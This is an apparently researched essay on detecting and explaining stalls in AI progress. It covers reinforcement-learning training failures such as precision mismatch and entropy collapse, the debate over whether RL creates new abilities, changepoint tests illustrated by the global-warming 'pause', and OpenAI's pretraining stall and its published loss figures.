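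The longest test was less demanding than it sounds. By the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its gain at 50,000 hours and made only about another 5% by 100,000. The estimated ceiling also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours and got an asymptote of 1.0. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid was much more accurate here, but someone with only the early data could not have been sure of that.

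Several popular adjustments, such as penalties for long answers, mainly changed efficiency, while the choice of loss function and the numerical precision changed the level at which performance plateaued. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error. The 0.52 is approximate because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, but it would have looked like a limit to anyone who kept the original precision.

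The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team combined it with their other improvements. Reverting any single component of the finished recipe mainly reduced efficiency and left the ceiling about the same, so several of the improvements must have been able to compensate for one another. An engineer who tests fixes one at a time on a good recipe could wrongly conclude that none of them affects the ceiling.

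### Two programs that disagree about one model

The last layer's precision matters because laboratories use two programs to run the same model. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a fast inference engine generates the answers and a separate training program recomputes each token's probability and calculates the gradients. Both use the same weights, but they may round at different points. One might round an intermediate result to 16 bits while the other keeps it in 32 bits, even if both produce 16-bit outputs. The model then trains on answers from a slightly different version of itself.

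These differences can add up over a long answer. If the training program makes every token 0.1% more likely than the inference engine does, it makes an 8,000-token answer about 3,000 times as likely. If the errors are instead random, they mostly cancel, and the typical difference is only about 9%. The danger therefore comes from errors that are consistently in one direction and from occasional large disagreements.

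The standard correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by

k = p/q

where p is the token's probability according to the training program and q is its probability according to the inference engine. A token with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 gets a weight of 1.5. This removes the bias for each token, but a few tokens with enormous ratios can swamp the rest. Developers therefore usually cap the ratio or discard such tokens, and accept some bias in return.

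In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the rounding errors that cause the disagreement by replacing BF16 with FP16. BF16 is the format behind the rounding errors in pretraining, and FP16 is an older 16-bit format with a narrower range. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors in FP16 are about eight times smaller. Pretraining needs BF16's wide range, but that range matters less in reinforcement learning because the sizes of the model's weights and activations are largely settled by the time it starts.

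Their test resembles the 2015 argument that exposed a false limit on network depth, because both began by showing that better performance was possible. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%.

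With BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then got worse. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A correction based on whole answers kept training stable and reached 95%, though it learned slowly. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training was also stable when the training program used BF16 but answers were generated in 32-bit numbers, so coarse arithmetic in the training program was not enough to cause the collapse. However, this made generation nearly three times slower, which is impractical for large runs.

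Qi and colleagues also found that the disagreement grew before each collapse, so engineers can monitor it as a possible warning sign. They cite earlier work in which a 32-bit last layer failed to prevent collapse. That result is compatible with the higher ceiling in the Meta experiments, since a partial fix that helps one training recipe may not be enough for another.

Switching to FP16 has not ended the problem. Values in very large models may exceed its range, and developers who want generation to use less compute are moving to even less precise formats. In mixture-of-experts models, the inference engine and the training program may also choose different experts for the same token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the experts the inference engine used and make the training program use the same ones.

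Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that these routing disagreements greatly increase the number of extreme differences. They also showed that a fixed cap on k treats tokens unequally. Suppose the cap is 2. For a token with p = 0.5, it takes effect when the two programs' odds differ by a factor of 3, but for one with p = 0.99 they must differ by a factor of 101. Their correction tightens the cap as p rises:

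k ≤ 1 + λ(1 − p)

where λ is a constant that the developer chooses. It had the best average score among the methods they tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models. They compared scores and did not fit asymptotes, so the correction may raise the ceiling or may only speed up learning.

### Entropy collapse

A run can also stall because the model stops trying different things. *Entropy* measures how varied its choices are. For each token the model generates, entropy is the probability-weighted average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and discovers fewer new solutions, which narrows its choices further. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this feedback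 loop as the main threat to a stable run.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Two-thirds of the training brought less than 7% of the gain. When they did nothing to control entropy, performance followed

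R = −a·e^H + b

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of −a + b. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is about 20% at an entropy of 0.7 and 38% at 0.1. The ceiling is 40%, so a model that has reached 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain.

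For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve, which suggested that the model and its data set the ceiling.

But Cui and colleagues then exceeded this ceiling. They showed that entropy falls when tokens the model already favours have high advantages, and rises when rare tokens do. A tiny fraction of tokens accounts for much of the effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 on their measure of this relationship, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Penalising large changes to the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and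 from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Because the ordinary runs had already levelled off, this looks more like a higher limit on accuracy than faster learning.

Rewarding entropy directly either had little effect, made entropy explode, or held it steady without improving accuracy over other methods. The level of entropy therefore cannot be the whole explanation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages and adjusts their weight in training.

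Other results weaken the case for a link between entropy and performance. Khatri and colleagues found that entropy fell almost identically with a small and a large batch size, although the large one gave much better results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to experiments in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not be universal. Near-zero entropy in a stalled run is a good reason to try a repair, but low entropy in a run that is still improving may be harmless.

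### Sharpened skills or new ones

Even a well-run training run might be limited by what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the made-up example below, training improves one skill and destroys another.

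| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models did better than their base models after reinforcement learning when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)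 fell.

The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one collection, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The trained model's loss of variety explained only part of the gap between the two models, because some of the gap remained when its output was made as random as the base model's.

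If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model limits how far this kind of reinforcement learning can go, but their runs levelled off far below that limit. For all six algorithms they tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so a stalled pass@1 could still have plenty of room to rise. They also left open whether much longer training would change the result.

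Mingjie Liu and colleagues examined that possibility in *ProRL* (2025). According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported that it found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on prolonged training of a model of the same size, describes in detail how such a run can stall and recover.

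NVIDIA's engineers used a penalty that keeps the model close to a *reference policy*, a saved copy of itself. This helps preserve entropy, but as the model improves and moves away from the copy, the penalty can dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To fix this, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. Near the end of the first stage, performance on validation problems became unstable and fell. It started improving again after a reset, with the same settings and limit on answer length. The gains slowed again in the fifth stage and resumed after two further resets, but the engineers had also doubled the number of attempts per problem, so the resets may not be the only cause.

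Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles compared with the starting model. The first recovery is good evidence that the stall was a training artifact. It does little to settle the argument over new abilities, because pass@1 can rise a lot without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that both sides could be right, depending on the task. They trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue's group had reported, in which pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems,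 adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

After training, the 14-billion-parameter model used fewer strategies per question, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.24 before. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen coverage as well as narrow it. So a higher pass@1024 could mean either that training created an ability or that it made a very rare one common enough to observe.

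### The returns to more compute

A training method can keep working and still become too expensive to scale much further. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways to improve OpenAI's reasoning models, spending more compute on reinforcement learning or letting the finished model use more compute on each answer. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much training compute. If the relationship holds at other scales, the training multiple is the square of the per-answer multiple, so matching the gain from 10 times as much compute per answer would take 100 times as much training compute.

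Such increases were practical at first because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. According to figures that Khatri and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. It could therefore grow about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. Ord estimates that this growth would improve performance only about as much as a fivefold increase in compute per answer. Beyond that point, each further tenfold increase would raise total training compute more than fivefold. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, and most later gains from this approach to come from longer and more expensive answers.

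The way reinforcement learning works also gives a reason to expect weak returns. A model may have to write thousands of tokens to get a pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a companion essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about this difference.

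Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that using more compute per answer is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already do, but disputes how long the burden of inference costs will last. It argues that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, that training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It also argues that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of compute per answer. This last claim depends on whether training creates new abilities, which is still unsettled.

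The objection about efficiency is the strongest of these, because Ord's ratio describes particular models and training recipes. In the Meta experiments, the larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So a better base model can gain more from each hour of this training. But for any one model and set of problems, performance still levels off. According to the sigmoid, the 100,000-hour run had only about 2% of its total gain left, however much longer it continued.

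No formula is yet reliable enough to show how far reinforcement learning can go. Cheng and colleagues tested two in 2026, a sigmoid with a ceiling and a straight line on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. How well each predicted later training depended on the training data and the test. The progress of the newest models does not settle the question either, because OpenAI's pretraining also began improving faster in early 2026, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

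## How changepoint tests work and how much data they need

A laboratory can rerun a stalled model to find out what went wrong, but outsiders usually have only scores and release dates. Scores scatter around any trend, so several models in a row can disappoint by chance even though progress has not slowed. An analyst therefore has to check that a slowdown occurred before looking for its cause. Changepoint tests do this by comparing the bend in the data with the bends that chance alone would produce.

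### Fitting two lines

The basic model is a two-segment fit, in which two straight lines meet at a changepoint. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, write it as

y = α + β₁(x − γ) + noise, before date γ

y = α + β₂(x − γ) + noise, from date γ on

In this equation, y is the measurement at date x, α is the height of the line at the changepoint γ, and β₁ and β₂ are the slopes before and after it. If γ is unknown, the fit estimates it along with the slopes. Cotra and Denain describe OpenAI's pretraining loss as following this pattern, with one slope until early 2026 and a steeper one afterwards.

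Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed. The Chow test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It uses separate lines that need not meet, and computes

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds (a slope and an intercept), and the 4 is the total for both lines. With 17 points and no real change, F exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time, so analysts usually treat a higher value as significant.

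That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. More often, someone notices a bend in a chart and tests for a break there, or a program tries every date and keeps the largest F. The largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews calculated the higher threshold needed for this largest value, known as *sup-F*.

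The Bonferroni correction, a cruder remedy, multiplies the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing changed) by the number of dates tried. With 17 points and at least three on each side of the break, there are 12 possible dates, and the correction raises the threshold for F from 3.8 to 8.6. The higher threshold is somewhat too strict, because neighbouring dates divide the data in nearly the same way.

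### A worked example

Suppose a capability index rises 14 points a year, one model appears each quarter, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3. An analyst knows the old slope and the date on which the trend may have changed, and fits a separate line to the models released since then. The standard error of the new slope is

3/√Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is each model's release date in years and x̄ is the average date. After four models the sum is 0.31 and the standard error is 5.4 points a year. After six models the sum is 1.09 and the standard error is 2.9.

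If progress has stopped completely, the slope has changed by 14 points a year, which is 14/5.4 = 2.6 standard errors after four models and above the usual threshold of 1.96. If progress has halved, the change is 7 points a year, which is 1.3 standard errors after four models and 7/2.9 = 2.4 after six. The test can therefore detect a complete stop after a year, but it needs a year and a half to detect a halving.

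These figures describe an average case. Because of noise, the test would still miss a complete stop in progress about a quarter of the time after four models, and a halving of the rate of progress almost a third of the time after six.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the old trend and search for the date of the break. The table assumes 12 earlier models, at least three models on each side of the break, and a Bonferroni correction for the number of possible dates.

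| Models needed after the change | Full stop | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, old trend and date known | 4 | 6 |
| Separate lines, old trend estimated and date searched for | 5 | 8 |
| Joined lines, old trend and date known | 2 | 3 |
| Joined lines, old trend estimated and date searched for | 3 | 7 |

With separate lines, a test can detect a halving after 18 months if the date of the break is known, but needs two years if it has to search for the date. Joined lines need fewer models because the test also uses the growing distance between the new scores and the old line. Joined lines can mislead if scores jump at the break, as might happen when one release is far ahead of its predecessors.

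Less noise makes a change detectable sooner. If the standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 3, a halving would be visible after four models instead of six, when the old trend and the date of the change are known. Correlated errors make a change harder to detect. Successive models may share data or a base model, so if one falls below the trend, the next may too. In a long series where neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one calculated above.

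### Watching for a change as data arrive

Sup-F tests a whole series in retrospect. *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) can give a warning as each new model appears. For each new model, the analyst takes its shortfall from the old trend, subtracts a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the total rises above a set threshold, it triggers an alarm.

With an allowance of 1.5 points and a threshold of 15, suppose progress stops completely in the example above. The first three shortfalls average 3.5, 7 and 10.5 points, so the total rises to 2, 7.5 and then 16.5, and the alarm comes with the third model. If progress only slows by half, the alarm comes with the fifth. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but also more false ones.

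The method depends heavily on the estimate of the old trend. If the analyst overestimates the old slope by one point a year, a typical error with 12 models, the shortfalls grow steadily and trigger an alarm after about four years, even if progress never slows.

Another version of CUSUM looks for a single change in the average of a finished series. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used it to date the point in training at which a small model began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. For each possible date t, they computed

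|average after t − average up to t|

and chose the date with the largest difference. For one type of sentence this gave step 30,000, near the end of training, while a second method gave step 8,200. One likely reason is that an average of only a few points is noisy. With 20 points, the difference between the first 18 and the last two is 1.7 times as noisy as the difference between two halves, so the largest difference often falls near one end of the series. Weighting the differences by the number of points on each side corrects for this.

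*Bayesian online detection* updates the probability of a change after every observation. The analyst first decides how likely a change is at any one time, say 5%. In a simplified version of the example, progress either stopped at a known date or continued. If the next two models fall short by 3.5 and 7 points, as expected if progress stopped, their scores are 30 times as likely under a stop as under continued progress, and the probability of a stop rises from 5% to 61%. Starting from 1%, it would reach only 23%. The full method spreads the probability over many possible dates and slopes, so it usually needs more data. Its advantage is that the analyst has to state the starting assumption openly.

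### The supposed pause in global warming

Climate scientists have already had a long dispute over whether a noisy trend had slowed. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot, and temperatures then seemed to rise more slowly. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the warming rate for 1998 to 2012 at between a third and a half of the rate since 1951. More than two hundred articles discussed the supposed "pause" or "hiatus" (Risbey 2018), but few tested whether the trend had changed.

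Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, showed how the choice of start date can create the impression of a slowdown. In HadCRUT4, a British data set with particularly slow recent warming, temperatures rose by 0.003°C a year from 2001 to 2014, compared with 0.017°C a year from 1972 to 2000. The researchers simulated 10,000 series with steady warming and the same amount of random variation. A 14-year period chosen at random had less than a 2% chance of warming so slowly. But the 43 years from 1972 contain 30 such periods, and in 31% of the simulations at least one warmed that slowly. People had chosen 2001 to 2014 because the warming looked slow, so 31% is the relevant figure. The equivalent figure for NASA's data set was 73%.

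Many analyses also fitted separate lines before and after the break, which let the temperature jump there, although a jump is physically implausible because the oceans warm and cool slowly. When Rahmstorf's group applied the Chow test, which accounts for the possible jump, the p-value for a break in 2001 was 0.064 in HadCRUT4 and 0.295 in a US data set. Neither was significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the choice of date. With joined lines, there was not even 80% confidence in a change in any of the five data sets.

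Cahill and her co-authors searched the whole temperature record without choosing a date in advance. They found changes in the trend around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none later. To check whether their method could detect a pause, they ran it on 100 simulated records with no warming after 1998, and it detected the change in 92% of them. Finding no change after 1970 is therefore good evidence against a complete stop, but they did not run the same check for a partial slowdown like the one the IPCC described.

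Part of the apparent slowdown also came from the measurements. Ships had once supplied most sea temperature readings, but a growing share came from automatic buoys, which read about 0.12°C cooler than ships at the same place. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the buoys' share therefore lowered the average by 0.012°C, even if the sea stayed the same. In 2015 US government scientists corrected for this and for changes in how ships took temperatures, which raised the estimated warming rate for 1998 to 2012 from 0.039°C to 0.086°C per decade. After correction, warming from 2000 to 2014 was about as fast as in the second half of the twentieth century. No changepoint test could have found this error, because the uncorrected series did rise more slowly.

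The debate later turned to whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, found no change in the rate after the 1970s. In the updated HadCRUT series, the strongest candidate was a 53% increase after 2012, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. They calculated that this change would have been significant only if the new rate had been at least 0.039°C a year, more than double the old one.

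More data would make smaller changes detectable. An acceleration that began in 2010 would have to be at least 84% to be detectable in data through 2024, but only 58% with data through 2030 and 39% with data through 2040. Knowing the date of a change from separate evidence would also help. When Beaulieu's group ignored the correlation between neighbouring years, their method produced spurious breaks around 2000 and 2012.

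A changepoint test can miss a change that has already happened. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre at the time, a scientist said that satellite and ocean measurements, which vary less from year to year, already showed the Earth heating faster. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports that in 2026 Foster and Rahmstorf used the same statistical method as Beaulieu, but first removed natural variation from the temperature record, and found a significant acceleration. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was still less sure. Removing natural variation makes a test more sensitive, but the result then depends on estimating that variation correctly.

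### Simulated accelerations in AI progress

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test how soon a sudden acceleration in AI progress could be detected. They simulated a history of models and benchmarks in which the rate of progress doubled at a chosen date, then tried to detect the change from the simulated scores, using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

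With moderate noise, the tests detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

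These times are much shorter than those in the worked example, largely because the simulations had more data. A typical simulation had about 60 new models a year, or 10 to 15 in two to three months, although the analysis focused on those at the frontier. An outsider following only a few leading models would have to wait longer.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method always found it, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so 23% of alarms would be correct.

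The detection rule helps explain this. Ho's group fitted two segments, estimated the date of the break, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. They did not compare the change with its standard error or correct for having searched for the date. A slope fitted to very few models is so uncertain that, in the worked example, a separate line through two new models would show at least a doubling about 20% of the time even if nothing had changed. With four models this falls to 0.5%, if the date was fixed in advance. The researchers call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations, so the near-doubling it found in real scores from April 2024 should be treated as only a possible acceleration. A sup-F test with a calibrated threshold would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a change.

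### Are slowdowns harder to detect?

A standard test is equally sensitive to a rise and a fall of the same size. Beaulieu's group found that if the warming rate had changed by about 35% around 2010, the change would become detectable in about 2035, whether warming had sped up or slowed down.

People usually describe changes in AI progress as ratios, however, and a halving is harder to detect than a doubling. If an index rises 14 points a year, a doubling adds 14 points to the annual rate, which is as large a change as progress stopping completely. A halving removes only 7 points, and detecting a change half as large takes about 1.6 times as many models.

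A rule based on ratios would also raise more false alarms about slowdowns than about speedups. In the worked example, with four new models, a known changepoint date and no real change, the measured slope has a 10% chance of being at most half the old one and a 0.5% chance of being at least double.

Slowdowns can be even harder to detect because a developer may delay a model that barely improves on the last one, leaving fewer data points. If only two models appeared each year, there would be three after 18 months instead of six. The standard error of the new slope would be 4.2 points a year instead of 2.9, and a halving of the slope would no longer be detectable.

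Ho's group simulated only accelerations, so their estimate of two to three months does not apply to slowdowns. An analyst who finds no significant slowdown after a year should report the smallest slowdown the test could have detected. In the worked example, a test on a year of data could easily miss a halving of the rate of progress.

### Two changepoint studies from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a result divided by the time a model needs to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much time as the expert has a multiplier of 2. The paper fits trends to 17 models that were at the frontier when released.

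They computed the Chow F at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. To see how often chance alone would produce a value this large, they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and repeated the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it.

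Jaffe and Sherburn also included uncertainty about the break date in their margin of error. They resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and re-estimated the date each time. It fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples and on a nearby release in most of the others. The resulting 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Treating the date as known would have given 2.3 to 4.8 months, which is too narrow. The old doubling time was much less certain, at 6.6 to 54 months, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain even though the evidence for a break is strong.

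The same runs showed no significant break on a second measure, which compares final scores regardless of how much computing time the model used. The largest F was 7.2, again in December 2025. An ordinary Chow test would give a p-value of about 0.008, which would look like strong evidence of a break. Because the researchers had searched for the date, the correct p-value was 0.12. They therefore reported a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

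*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a less convincing analysis. It measures the share of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks that a single factor, general ability, explains. Krakauer recalculated this share as he added models in order of release, then applied CUSUM to the sequence of shares and found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004).

But each value in the sequence uses all the models behind the previous value plus one more, so the sequence drifts slowly even when the underlying data are pure noise. For example, the average of ten random numbers has a correlation of 0.95 with the average after adding an eleventh. Krakauer tested significance by comparing his sequence with 10,000 random reorderings. Reordering breaks up the slow drift, so an ordinary sequence of this kind can look exceptional compared with its shuffled versions. A gradual trend would also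 stand out, even with no sudden change. Krakauer acknowledges both problems, which leave the p-value with little meaning. A sounder test would simulate new models with no change in their structure, then repeat the entire calculation, including the overlapping windows.

### Why a trend changed

Even a well-designed test cannot identify the cause of a change. Beaulieu and colleagues quote the IPCC's definition of detection as showing that something has changed "without providing a reason for that change". Cahill's group found that warming had stopped around 1940 and resumed around 1970. They could explain the interruption because scientists knew from other evidence that warming from greenhouse gases and cooling from pollution particles had nearly balanced in those years. The temperature record alone would have fit many other explanations.

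A second data series can sometimes rule out one explanation for a break. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of its release date, and the break remained. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Faster progress in general capability therefore cannot account for the whole acceleration. The result does not show whether developers had begun training for this skill, had found a better method, or had crossed some threshold that made the tasks much easier.

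A fall in the slope of a capability index is just as ambiguous. More models on the same slower trend would make the slowdown more certain, but they wouldn't show whether the cause was a limit of the method, a training fault, slower growth in compute or a benchmark ceiling.

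## OpenAI's pretraining stall and its end in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's pretrained models hardly improved from early 2023 to the end of 2025, then began to fall quickly in 2026. OpenAI did not publish the figures until November 2026. Until then, outsiders argued about a possible plateau without seeing the company's loss curve.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that employees who had tried Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, said it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They also said it was not reliably better at some tasks, including coding. Days later Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a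 conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of human text was not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that there was no wall, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected scaling to continue. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next flagship model and run into new problems each time.

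These reports contained three different claims: the new models were disappointing, good text was running out, and particular training runs had gone wrong. All three could be true, but only the claim about text describes a limit of the method.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model. It did not publish the model's size or compute. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder who had left, put the pretraining compute at roughly ten times that of GPT-4. OpenAI published these scores, with o3-mini as an example of a smaller model trained to reason by reinforcement learning:

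| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test listed, and far higher than both GPT-4o and o3-mini on factual knowledge. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on the three tests that reward long reasoning. GPT-4.5 also cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API that summer.

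The same month, three of the people who built it described the run in a recorded conversation with Altman. They had started preparing about two years earlier and began training with known problems still unsolved. One set of errors puzzled them for some time because the symptoms looked unrelated. The engineers voted on the likeliest cause, but few of them had suspected the actual one, a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in the widely used PyTorch library. Certain data triggered a rarely used code path in which the function sometimes read from the wrong place in memory. Fixing the bug removed all the symptoms at once.

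The bug was a training artifact in the strict sense, but it cannot explain the stall, because the team fixed it during the run and OpenAI's loss stayed flat for about another year. The team said the finished model had met their target of ten times the effective compute of GPT-4. In the same conversation, they said that loss had continued to fall predictably with scale, and that the test they trusted most was loss on OpenAI's internal code, because no copy of that code existed on the public internet.

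### What an outsider could infer in 2025

GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining run could still improve a model. But reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics and programming by more, and the resulting models were cheaper to run, which is a possible reason for a company to stop scaling up pretraining. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the absence of another leap was weak evidence about what an even larger run would have achieved.

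Better evidence came at the end of the year. In November Google released Gemini 3, and Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind attributed much of its progress to improved pretraining and said he saw no walls. The Information reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told colleagues that the company had solved important problems in its own pretraining. He said it could now give a small model knowledge that had previously required a much bigger one.

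A stall at one company is probably not caused by a limit of its method if another developer keeps improving with the same general method. By December 2025, outsiders had good reason to think OpenAI's trouble was fixable or partly the result of its own choices. They couldn't tell how large the missing improvement was, because OpenAI had published no loss figures to compare.

### The record of 22 November 2026

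Pachocki published the figures because he wanted laboratories to use loss as a shared measure of progress, and he acknowledged that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position. The approximate values below for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心. The last column converts each loss to the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

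| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

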